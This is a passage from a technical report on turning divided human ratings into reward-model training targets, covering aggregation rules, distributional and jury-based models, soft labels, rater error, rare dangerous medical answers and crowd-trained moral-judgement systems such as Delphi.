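One option is to choose the answer with the highest average value, which would be B in the 60/40 example. Another, Nash welfare, multiplies people's values together and so favours answers with broad approval. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 units to everyone with one worth 3 units to half the people and 1 unit to the other half. Both average 2 units, but multiplying the values for one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare selects the first.

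Both rules need information about how much people care. If each rater makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, because each answer wins half the time in both cases. In some simplified models, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell such populations apart. A developer should therefore record which votes came from the same person.

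A third option, the maximal lottery, needs only comparisons. It picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat it on average in a majority vote. If majorities of equal size prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it picks each a third of the time. If one answer beats all the others, it always picks that one. In the earlier three-answer example it would pick A, so it doesn't protect a minority with strong preferences.

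A maximal lottery has the best worst-case guarantee of any rule that uses only anonymous comparisons. Halpern and colleagues measure the possible loss as the highest achievable average value divided by the average value of the chosen answer. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with values between 0 and 1 multiplied by a large number η, this ratio can reach about η/2 under a maximal lottery and at least about η under a reward model trained in the usual way. As η grows, people more reliably pick the answer they prefer, and their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer it.

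Whichever rule is used to aggregate the ratings, the trained model may not follow it. A reward model can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters determine all its scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order, even when every rater agrees which is better, if fitting other comparisons reduces the loss more. Rare cases are especially vulnerable to this error because they contribute few comparisons.

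### Predicting a range of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of a preference is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A large *s* suggests that people would judge the answer differently. A cautious developer can then rank answers by a low point in the range, such as the score that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. If a harmful answer has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, that score is −2.0. For a safe refusal with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is −0.2, so the refusal wins despite its lower mean.

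They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model was given no labels showing which standard applied. They then measured how often it scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into doing something harmful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
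|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the low point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows are for a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores instead of assuming a bell curve. Predicting a range helped only when it was used cautiously in the ranking. The experiment tested the reward model's choices without training an assistant on them.

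The method doesn't solve the 60/40 problem. If A wins 60% of comparisons, the bell-curve version must give A the higher mean, because a bell curve with 60% of its area above zero has a positive mean. But the actual difference in value is 1 for most people and −10 for the rest, which averages −3.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

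Numerical scores could solve this problem, since fitting a model to them by least squares recovers the average score. But people may use the scale differently, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate their scores. The paper also warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues trained their own reward model to learn whether each rater found an answer slightly or significantly better. It rated divided comparisons as more contested than agreed ones 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted raters' choices about as accurately as an ordinary reward model. The earlier bell-curve method was slightly worse at detecting disagreement, at 55% and 57%, and it predicted raters' choices on MultiPref with only 53% accuracy, compared with 66% for the ordinary model. These results are modest, but a developer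 could still use such a model to decide which comparisons need more raters.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single score but make its size depend on agreement. They subtract a margin *m* in the training loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), with m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2).

With ten votes, *m* is 1 if they are unanimous, 0.4 if they split seven to three, and 0 if they split evenly. When the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 1.31 for a unanimous comparison and 0.69 for an evenly split one, so training separates the scores further when people agree. The votes in the experiment came from ten runs of the language model Llama 3 70B rather than from people.

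The test set had 150 comparisons from six datasets. Three people estimated how ten others would split on each, and the researchers correlated the average estimate with the reward model's predictions. On questions with several acceptable answers, the margin raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63. It made almost no difference on questions with one right answer (0.80 in both cases). On the two datasets the model hadn't trained on, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

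This evidence is tentative because it uses only 25 comparisons per dataset and the target is estimated votes. Artificial votes are also risky for rare cases. If the language model misses a dangerous dose, all ten runs may give the same wrong answer, and if the original label is also wrong, the margin will make the reward model more confident in the error. Votes from people with relevant knowledge would be safer, but an answer may not have received any.

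### Choosing whose votes count

If 2.5% of raters are nurses and five random raters judge each answer, there is an 88% chance that none of the five is a nurse. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam et al., 2022) proposes predicting the missing votes with a model that learns how each rater judges different texts. A developer then chooses which people or groups should decide. For answers about medication, the developer could fill most of the seats on a simulated jury with nurses.

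Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model combines the text with the rater's identity and information such as gender, race and political affiliation. To judge a new comment, it draws 100 juries that match the developer's specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

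On a scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment. With only group information, the error was 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard model did worst for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

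The researchers also asked 18 online moderators to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. These changed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions on whether comments were toxic. Two random raters disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose decisions changed, compared with 37% on the others. Some of the changes may come from the new prediction method rather than from who was on the juries, since the comparison didn't separate the two. It also doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

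For rare cases, the predictions are only as good as the ratings they are based on. The model may be able to predict how nurses would react to a new answer about medication if they have already rated many such answers. With only a few of their ratings, it will rely more on people who otherwise rate like them but may not recognise a dangerous dose. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying too much on other raters, which could erase the views of small groups while giving developers false confidence that they had included them.

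### Separate judgements or one decision

The case for keeping minority judgements separate is that merging them into an average hides whose needs it leaves out. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train a reward model for each group, or adapt one to each user. An assistant could then show several answers or pick the one that suits the user. In the Pell Grant example, it could ask about the student's finances, which would reveal their income and remove most of the conflict.

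The opposing argument is that many systems have to make one decision. A content filter either removes a comment or leaves it up, so Gordon and colleagues end with a single verdict. Choosing the jury openly makes the decision easier to challenge, but it also gives the developer power to exclude people. Separate reward models can also do harm if they favour answers that confirm each user's existing beliefs. If nurses recognise a lethal dose that others miss, their judgement should apply to everyone, because the dose is just as dangerous for users who don't recognise it.

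Small groups also give noisy estimates. Suppose a developer wants to know the average score that nurses would give an answer. By the earlier formula for shared bias, the average of *n* nurses' scores has an expected squared error of σ²/n, and the average of a very large general crowd has one of d², where *d* is the difference between the nurses' average and everyone's. The nurses' own average is therefore better when

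n > σ²/d².

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the groups differ by 2 points, two nurses are better than any general crowd. If the groups differ by only half a point, it takes at least 17 nurses to do better than any general crowd.

The developer usually doesn't know *d* and has to estimate it from the same few ratings. If the developer tests many groups, some will appear to differ by chance. When nurses differ from other raters on one dangerous dose, it may be an accident, but the same difference on 50 dangerous doses is good evidence that nurses see something others miss. Combining the small group's average with the general one reduces the noise, but it also weakens the minority's judgement in the cases where it matters most. The jury-learning interface doesn't allow a jury to be formed from a group with too few raters, and prompts the developer to collect more ratings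 from that group.

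## Training the reward model on pooled labels

A developer has to turn the raters' votes into a number in the reward model's training loss. Suppose nine raters compare answers A and B, and six prefer A. Let d = r(A) − r(B). The model then predicts that a rater chooses A with probability σ(d).

### Four targets for one split vote

The simplest target is the majority's choice:

majority loss = −log σ(d).

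A soft label keeps the split by giving each outcome its share of the votes:

soft loss = −(6/9) log σ(d) − (3/9) log σ(−d).

The developer can also treat every vote as a training example. The average loss over the nine votes is

separate loss = [6 × (−log σ(d)) + 3 × (−log σ(−d))] / 9,

which is the soft loss written differently. Finally, the developer can replace 6/9 with *q*, the probability that A really is better, given who voted for it and how reliable they are:

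weighted loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d).

In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) train classifiers with a loss of this form and compute *q* with the Dawid-Skene model.

Training changes the scores according to the slope of the loss. The slope of −log σ(d) is σ(d) − 1, and the slope of −log σ(−d) is σ(d). Averaging over the nine votes gives

[6(σ(d) − 1) + 3σ(d)] / 9 = σ(d) − 6/9,

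exactly the slope of the soft loss. For all four targets, the slope is the model's prediction minus the target.

For the weighted label, suppose the six raters who chose A are each right 60% of the time and the three who chose B are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and the two answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are (0.6/0.4)⁶ × (0.2/0.8)³, or 0.18, so *q* is 0.15.

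| Training target | Value | Push on d when the scores are equal | Where d settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | +0.50 | Nowhere; it keeps growing |
| Soft label | 0.67 | +0.17 | 0.69 |
| Nine separate votes | 0.67 on average | +0.17 | 0.69 |
| Reliability-weighted label | 0.15 | −0.35 | −1.73 |

A five-to-four split and a unanimous vote produce the same majority label, so majority labels lose information about disagreement that soft labels and separate votes keep. A soft label doesn't show the number of raters, since six votes out of nine and two out of three both give 0.67. If the developer sums the losses from separate votes instead of averaging them within each case, a case with nine votes counts nine times as much as a case with one.

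The share of votes an answer receives differs from the probability that it is the better answer. If all nine raters are right 60% of the time and vote six to three for A, the probability that A is better is 0.77, not 0.67. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the distribution of votes is the correct target when the data are genuinely uncertain. That target suits questions about a community's preferences, but for questions of fact, *q* is better if the developer can estimate it.

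### What the choice of target changes

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, explain why majority labels spoil calibration. If each rater has a 67% chance of choosing A, the majority of nine raters chooses A 86% of the time. A model trained on majority labels for many such comparisons learns a score difference of 1.78 instead of 0.69. In their mathematical model, this exaggeration grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters.

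Majority labels also discard useful information. When training uses every vote, the variance of the learned ranking rule shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where *m* is the number of raters per case. With majority labels, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so nine raters reduce it by a factor of about three instead of nine. But the faster rate requires votes that follow the model's formula. If they don't, extra raters may no longer reduce the variance when training uses every vote, while with majority labels they still reduce it at the slower rate. Majority labels are therefore of some use as a safeguard when nobody knows how raters make mistakes.

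Cheng and colleagues tested this on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 workers' labels for each. Training on all the votes gave lower error and better calibration. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, the two methods hardly differed, because people were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Training on all the votes did better on the 441 images where at most 90% of people agreed. Both tests measured error as disagreement with the workers' votes, so they could not detect a mistake that most workers shared.

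A developer can also train the model on one vote at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that a randomly drawn vote gives the same slope as the soft label on average, but with more noise. In the example, a single vote pushes *d* by +0.50 or −0.50, with an average of +0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.47. On CIFAR-10H, models trained on single votes and on soft labels were both right on about 87% of images with a calibration error of 1.9%, compared with 85.7% and 7.0% for majority labels.

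Training passed over the images 200 times and drew a new vote for each image on every pass. Keeping each drawn vote for 50 passes made the model much worse at predicting the distribution of votes. If a rare case has nine expensive ratings and the reward model sees each comparison only once, the model would learn from one vote and never use the other eight. A soft label lets it use all nine.

The evidence from reward models is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried raters' average preference as a soft label in the Bradley-Terry loss and concluded that soft labels can be hard to use effectively. Zhang and colleagues had found that training on every vote didn't shrink the differences between the reward model's scores on comparisons that divided raters. A soft label records how raters split on a training case, but on a new case the model must predict disagreement from the text alone.

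A hard label doesn't have to follow the majority. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) marked an emotion as present if any annotator chose it. A classifier trained on these labels had a higher F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, than one trained on vote shares (0.616 versus 0.589, averaged over emotions). The classifier trained on vote shares better matched the annotators' uncertainty. For a rare class, lowering the cutoff reduces misses, and a one-vote rule is the lowest possible cutoff.

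### Ties and slight preferences

Raters can also express uncertainty directly, by calling two answers tied or one slightly better. But Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the developers of Llama 3 collected four strengths of preference, merged the two strongest and dropped the rest.

Liu, Pan and colleagues instead give each grade a number between 0 and 1 and put it in the soft loss in place of 6/9. They require these numbers to be unbiased, meaning that raters' labels for any comparison must average to the share of the population that prefers A. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, raters with the options 0, 0.5 and 1 would meet this requirement by calling it a tie 40% of the time and choosing A 60% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. To make unbiased labels more likely, the researchers suggest telling raters that "slightly better"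 means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

Their theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a type of model can fit random noise. If the labels are unbiased, this complexity is never higher with a graded scale than with a yes-or-no scale. Both scales would lead to the same reward model given unlimited data, but when data is limited, the graded scale gives the model less random variation to mistake for a pattern. Lower complexity reduces an upper limit on the model's error but does not guarantee higher accuracy. The theorem also applies when the label is the share of yes votes among nine, provided that each vote is unbiased.

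The condition treats the population's preference as the right answer. If 67% of people would prefer a fluent answer that gives a dangerous dose, the unbiased label is 0.67 in favour of that answer. The paper supports the condition with Francis Galton's 1907 article about a competition in which 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than its actual weight. The organisers could check the guesses by weighing the ox, but the condition includes no independent check on the crowd.

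Liu, Pan and colleagues used a large reward model to produce preference probabilities, converted these into labels with different numbers of grades, and then trained two small reward models. The "familiar" data came from the same dataset as the training data, and the "unfamiliar" data came from the benchmark RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, familiar | Llama, unfamiliar | Gemma, familiar | Gemma, unfamiliar |
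|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels helped much more on unfamiliar data. However, the large reward model ranked first on RewardBench at the time, so a small model that copied it more closely would do better there. The experiment used no human raters, so it doesn't show whether human grades are unbiased.

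In another test, the number of comparisons stayed at 32,768 while the share of ties varied. With 25% to 75% ties, accuracy on familiar data rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On unfamiliar data, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.7. When every comparison was a tie, the models did no better than guessing, since they could satisfy every label by giving all answers the same score.

Huang and colleagues' reliability-guided method discards ties, but a reward model can also be trained on them. Suppose two raters prefer a fluent answer that gives a dangerous dose, while two others notice the dose and prefer the safe answer. A label of 0.5 would weaken any preference the model already had for the dangerous answer, but it would also keep the model from scoring the safe answer much higher than the dangerous one.

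### Random errors and errors with a pattern

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes careless raters much as Cai and Li do. Each rater judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful rater would choose A 90% of the time, a rater with η = 0.8 chooses it 82% of the time. The score difference that the reward model learns falls from 2.20 to 1.52, but A still ranks first, as it would at any η above zero. Because these errors don't depend on the content of the answers, they cancel over many similar comparisons. This probably helped the blood-cell classifiers that missed fewer blasts than their training labels did.

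A reward model learns raters' mistakes when most labels for a recognisable kind of case are wrong in the same direction. Suppose that raters judge most medical answers well, but 70% of them prefer a fluent answer with a dangerous dose to a safe answer. The reward model learns to score the dangerous answer 0.85 points higher, and more comparisons of this kind only make that estimate more precise. If 40% of raters made the mistake, the model would score the safe answer 0.41 points higher.

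Even random labeling errors can do harm when cases are rare. Suppose each label independently has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the training data contain 1,000 similar cases, most of their labels will almost certainly be right. With ten cases, there is a 15% chance that at least half of the labels are wrong.

Real preference data contain many doubtful labels. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. On about a quarter of the training comparisons, the models on average preferred the answer the rater had rejected. The researchers also ranked a separate set of comparisons by how strongly the models agreed with the rater. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 96% of the comparisons at the top and 16% of those at the bottom. Reward models trained only on the most doubtful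 fifth of the training data learned largely reversed preferences and did worse than chance.

Wang and colleagues report that standard methods for noisy labels were poorly suited to preference data because they assume that errors are unrelated to content. They replaced each label with a soft label based on the ten models' average score difference. If the models score the rater's choice two points lower than the other answer, the label for that choice becomes σ(−2), or 0.12, which nearly reverses the vote. This helps when the models are right and the rater was careless, but if all ten models have learned to score fluent answers higher, it overrides the few raters who noticed a dangerous dose.

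### More raters or more cases

With 9,000 ratings, a developer can have nine raters judge each of 1,000 cases or one rater judge each of 9,000. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled comparison for the Skywork-Reward-V2 models at 10 to 70 cents. At those prices, either plan costs between $900 and $6,300.

In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared relabelling existing examples with labelling new ones, using 12 datasets with errors added to the known labels. On the mushroom dataset, when each label had a 60% chance of being right, relabelling the same 100 examples worked better than labelling new ones. At 80%, labelling new examples worked better than relabelling a fixed set of 50. Relabelling is therefore most useful when labels are poor and the model already has enough examples to learn from.

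Khetan and colleagues derive a similar result from a limit on a classifier's error. For a fixed number of ratings and equally accurate raters, the limit is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β),

where *r* is the number of raters per case and β is the average probability that the weighted label gives to the wrong answer. The numerator grows because there are fewer cases, and β falls because each case has a better label. If the raters' accuracy is known, the formula gives these values:

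| Each rater right | 1 rater per case | 3 raters per case | 9 raters per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25.0 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Lower values are better, and a single rater per case is best when raters are more than about 82.5% accurate. In Khetan and colleagues' experiments, single labels did better even with much less accurate raters, including when real workers labeled objects in photographs. But this depended on their method, which judges raters by how often they agree with the model during training. With the standard rater model and simulated workers, five labels per case gave better results than one.

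*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) also found that extra votes on a case quickly become less useful. It predicted one person's label for the emotion in a line of dialogue from other people's labels of the same line. In three datasets, a second vote improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Adding cases does not always help either. In an earlier version of the Skywork data, 12 million extra comparisons that had not been carefully checked produced almost no gain.

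### The same budget when cases are rare

Khetan and colleagues' theorem assumes that half of the cases belong to each class. Suppose instead that 1% of answers contain a dangerous dose, and that each rater independently flags 70% of the dangerous answers and 5% of the safe ones. A third plan is now possible, in which one rater judges 6,000 answers and eight more judge each of the roughly 340 that the first rater flags. This takes about 8,700 ratings. If five flags out of nine count as "dangerous", the plans compare as follows:

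| Plan | Dangerous answers in the sample | Dangerous answers flagged | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater on 9,000 answers | 90 | 63 | About 446 |
| Nine raters on 1,000 answers | 10 | 9 | About 0 |
| One rater on 6,000 answers, eight more on flagged ones | 60 | About 40 | About 0 |

The single-rater plan can still work if dangerous doses share a feature the model can detect. The model could then learn from the difference in flag rates, which are 70% for answers with dangerous doses and only 5% for others. If the dangerous answers look like the rest, the 446 false alarms outweigh the 63 correct flags. The third plan gets four times as many correct flags as giving every answer nine raters, but it leaves about 20 dangerous answers labeled "safe". If raters tend to overlook the same doses, it will mislabel more.

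Rare cases are also expensive to find, which favours collecting several ratings for each one. Suppose finding a case costs as much as three ratings. The budget then buys 2,250 cases with one rating each, or half as many (1,125) with five. At this cost ratio, with labels that were right 60% of the time, Sheng and colleagues found that five labels per case beat one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other.

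They also let a program choose which cases to relabel. Choosing the cases where both the votes and the model were uncertain gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly. They warn against choosing cases only by how divided the votes are, because cases with a unanimous wrong label are then never relabelled. If the first three raters all overlooked a dangerous dose, for example, that case would keep its wrong label.

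Accuracy is a weak measure of performance on rare classes in these tests. In two of the datasets, 6% and 8% of examples were positive. The best selection rule reached 93.8% and 94.0% accuracy on these, while a classifier that always answered "negative" would have reached about 93.9% and 92.3%.

### Giving rare cases more weight

A developer who has only a few rare cases can multiply the loss on each one by a weight *w*. If 10 of 10,000 comparisons are rare and each has a weight of 100, the rare cases' share of the total weight rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. The weight doesn't change the target for any single comparison. With a soft label of 0.67, *d* would still settle at 0.69 if the model could adjust it independently. The weight matters because all comparisons share the same parameters, and because training usually ends after one pass.

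The effect on calibration depends on what the developer up-weights. If a model predicts whether an answer is dangerous, giving dangerous answers a weight of *w* multiplies the predicted odds of danger by *w*. With a weight of 99, a true probability of 1% is predicted as 50%. Subtracting ln(*w*) from the predicted logit corrects this. In pairwise training, up-weighting every comparison about medication does not change the vote shares. But if six raters prefer A and three prefer B, tripling the weight of the votes for B raises its share from 33% to 60% and reverses the preference. That may be appropriate if those three raters are nurses, but the result no longer reflects what raters in general prefer.

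Errors gain weight too. The push from a comparison becomes w × (target − σ(d)), so one mislabelled rare case with a weight of 100 pulls as hard as 100 mislabelled ordinary ones. With 10 rare comparisons at that weight and 9,990 ordinary ones, the effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,990² / 109,990 ≈ 1,100.

Random errors therefore disturb the average as much as they would in a dataset of about 1,100 equally weighted comparisons.

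Up-weighting works badly when each flag comes from a single rater. In the plan with one rater per answer, it would amplify 446 false alarms along with the 63 correct flags. The 27 dangerous answers that the raters missed would keep a weight of 1 and continue to train the model to treat such answers as safe. It makes more sense to collect extra ratings on the flagged answers before increasing their weight.

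Methods that correct for random errors can also produce large weights. Khetan and colleagues discuss an earlier method that weights the label from a rater with accuracy *a* by a/(2a − 1) and the opposite label by −(1 − a)/(2a − 1). At 90% accuracy the weights are 1.13 and −0.13, but at 55% they are 5.5 and −4.5. Multiplied by a rarity weight of 100, a single vote from the weaker rater would count 550 times. The weighted loss avoids this because *q* and 1 − *q* always lie between 0 and 1. At 55% accuracy they are 0.55 and 0.45, so an unreliable vote on a rare case has little effect until other raters confirm it.

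## Whether the trained model handles new cases

A reward model trained on pooled labels will mostly score answers that no rater has seen. Suppose raters have correctly flagged 100 answers that recommend dangerous doses of common painkillers, and the trained model then has to score an answer about a heart drug. It can be relied on to apply the lesson only under four conditions:

| Condition | How it might fail for the heart drug |
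|---|---|
| The new case shares features with cases that raters have judged | The model learned to recognise the painkillers by name and has no general feature for an excessive dose |
| Raters would apply the same standard to both | Raters accept more risk from a drug that treats a life-threatening condition |
| The model can represent the standard | The safe dose depends on the patient's kidneys, but the model gives each drug and each dose a fixed penalty |
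| Raters' errors are harder to learn than the standard | Raters missed some doses in fluent answers, and fluency is easier to detect than a wrong dose |

Some of the most detailed work on training models with crowd judgements and testing them on new situations comes from research on moral judgement. These models predict what people would say about a situation, which is close to what a reward model does, but most were never used to train a language model.

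### Predicting votes on new dilemmas

The website Moral Machine showed people a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million of these choices, made by 1.3 million people, to build a system that decides dilemmas nobody has voted on.

They described each outcome *x* by 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. For each voter, they estimated a list of weights β, one for each number, from the formula

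P(voter prefers x to z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where β · (x − z) multiplies each difference between the outcomes by its weight and adds up the results. They then averaged the weights of all voters. In a new dilemma, the system picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this choice is acceptable under a broad family of voting rules, including the Borda count and Copeland's rule. But the proof applies to the single averaged voter that replaces the population. In the earlier example with a 60/40 split, the two rules picked different winners because the two groups had different rankings, and one averaged voter cannot represent such a split.

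In 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes, the averaged model's choice matched the result of a vote among the individual voter models 98.2% of the time. With ten outcomes, it matched 95.1% of the time. Averaging therefore changed few decisions, but the predicted votes themselves can't be checked, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the new dilemmas. Each voter had made only about 14 choices, which is few for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with ten features, the group decision was right 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

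The system can handle a new combination of familiar features, such as two doctors and a dog against four children. It has no weight for a feature that the website never showed, such as a pedestrian's chance of surviving, so it treats outcomes that differ only in that feature as equal. Because the weights are fixed, they also can't express exceptions, such as when a voter cares about legal crossing only if the pedestrians are adults.

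Averaging weights also disadvantages minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed that when a population consists of two groups with different weights, the minority prevails in a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups' weights diverge. By their formula, a minority of 30% prevails in 26% of disputed cases if the two lists of weights are at right angles, and in 13% if the angle is 150 degrees. The minority still does better than it would under a direct majority vote on each case, which it would always lose. However, if the groups misreport their weights to gain influence, the majority wins every disputed case whenever the outcome is stable.

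Researchers still use such predicted voters. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) represents each country in the Moral Machine data by 24 learned weights and has these modeled countries vote on policies.

### Delphi

A language model does not need a list of features chosen in advance. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowd judgements of everyday situations. These judgements came mainly from educated white Americans. Delphi reads a short description of an action and replies with a verdict such as "it's rude".

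Delphi matched the crowd's label on 92.8% of situations held out from the same data. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, matched it on 79.5% without examples. Delphi reached 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the training examples, and 93.2% on the full test set when trained on all of them, so a thousand times as much data only about halved its errors. Most of the test situations must have been easy for a model that already knew a good deal about everyday life, so the overall score gives little information about how well Delphi handles unusual ones.

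Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple action. Delphi judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save a child to be okay, and killing one to please a child to be wrong. When added context changed people's judgement of an action, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction. It agreed with people 74.5% of the time when the size of the change also counted. Varied training examples seem to help. Delphi was more accurate when trained on a mixture of simple and more complex situations (89.7%) than on simple ones alone (87.1%), although the mixture was a seventh of the size. A developer could likewise ask raters to judge the same dose for an adult, a child and a patient with kidney disease instead of collecting more judgements about adults.

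Delphi also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it offensive. Visitors to its website soon found stranger judgments. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, it judged becoming a robot to be bad but becoming a cyborg to be acceptable. Few raters can have considered either question, so the difference probably reflects the wording more than any human standard.

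*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first version of Delphi, argues that the training data mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi's verdict against soy milk for someone with an allergy is medical advice, while its verdict against coffee for Mormons is a religious rule. If raters apply several standards under one label, a model may apply the wrong one to a new case. The paper also questions whether anyone can say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Developers have the same difficulty when they try to sample novel situations.

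### Adding crowd labels where the model fails

Jiang and colleagues then tried a remedy close to the one this report examines. They collected queries that Delphi had got wrong on its public website. Many were about social justice, and others were about trade-offs such as genocide for the greater good, which were under-represented in the training data. Crowd workers judged these queries, and the researchers used the new labels to train an improved model, Delphi+.

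The test combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, one of which was that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them (about 105), and Delphi+ 0.7% (about 57). The test statements came from templates and the new training cases came from users, so the labels helped with more than the queries raters had judged.

But rewording the statements to say that each group *should* have the right helped even more, with the original Delphi failing on only 0.2% of them. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been descriptions of how the world treats poor people rather than mistaken judgments about their rights. In such cases the developer needs a clearer question, not more ratings of the old one. The test also covers a weakness that the researchers already knew about and had chosen data to correct, so it does not show how Delphi+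 would do on unreported failures.

### Exceptions to rules

A model can learn a rule from common cases and then apply it where people would make an exception. For example, a dose of morphine that would kill most people can be appropriate for a patient who has taken the drug for months. If raters have only labeled cases where new patients received high doses, the rule "high doses are dangerous" fits all of their labels.

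Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that an early version of Delphi had trouble with illegal acts, including some that people might excuse, such as running a red light in an emergency. In *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Jin, Levine and colleagues collected cases in which breaking a rule might be permissible and compared language models' answers with people's. They also wrote a prompt that guides a model through steps based on human moral reasoning, such as considering the rule's purpose and what else is at stake. A model using this prompt beat seven existing language models by 6.2% on the F1 score. The models are old, but the result suggests that a model may have the knowledge needed to recognise an exception but fail to use it without guidance.

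Newer models respond to context. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on moral scenarios in which a person could keep or break a rule. In the basic versions, 19 models leaned towards keeping it, and most developers' newer releases leaned that way more strongly. When the researchers added details about consequences, emotions or relationships, most models became more willing to break the rule. This is an improvement only where people would make the same exception. Models can also overstate people's preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which larger models agreed closely with people's overall preferences on Moral Machine dilemmas but expressed them almost without exception, while people were more divided.

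A model also has to notice the detail that calls for an exception. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with members of the public. For each scenario, each listed the morally relevant features, explained why they mattered and reached a conclusion. Almost 600 other people then judged pairs of these responses without expert help. On 12 scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the public on any measure, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

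The researchers then used 12 unpublished scenarios, with the moral cues removed and the relevant features hidden among irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying those features. Judges preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to the human list about 53% of the time in the first experiment and about 41% of the time in the second. Once the features were identified, the models' reasoning and conclusions were about as good as people's.

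Several things changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from unfamiliar material and how much from the irrelevant details. The researchers had also selected the best of several human responses to each scenario, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, the result suggests that developers can make their tests of reward models too easy. If every test answer is two sentences long and one of those sentences gives the dose, the model doesn't have to pick out the relevant detail from irrelevant ones, which is the hardest part of the task.

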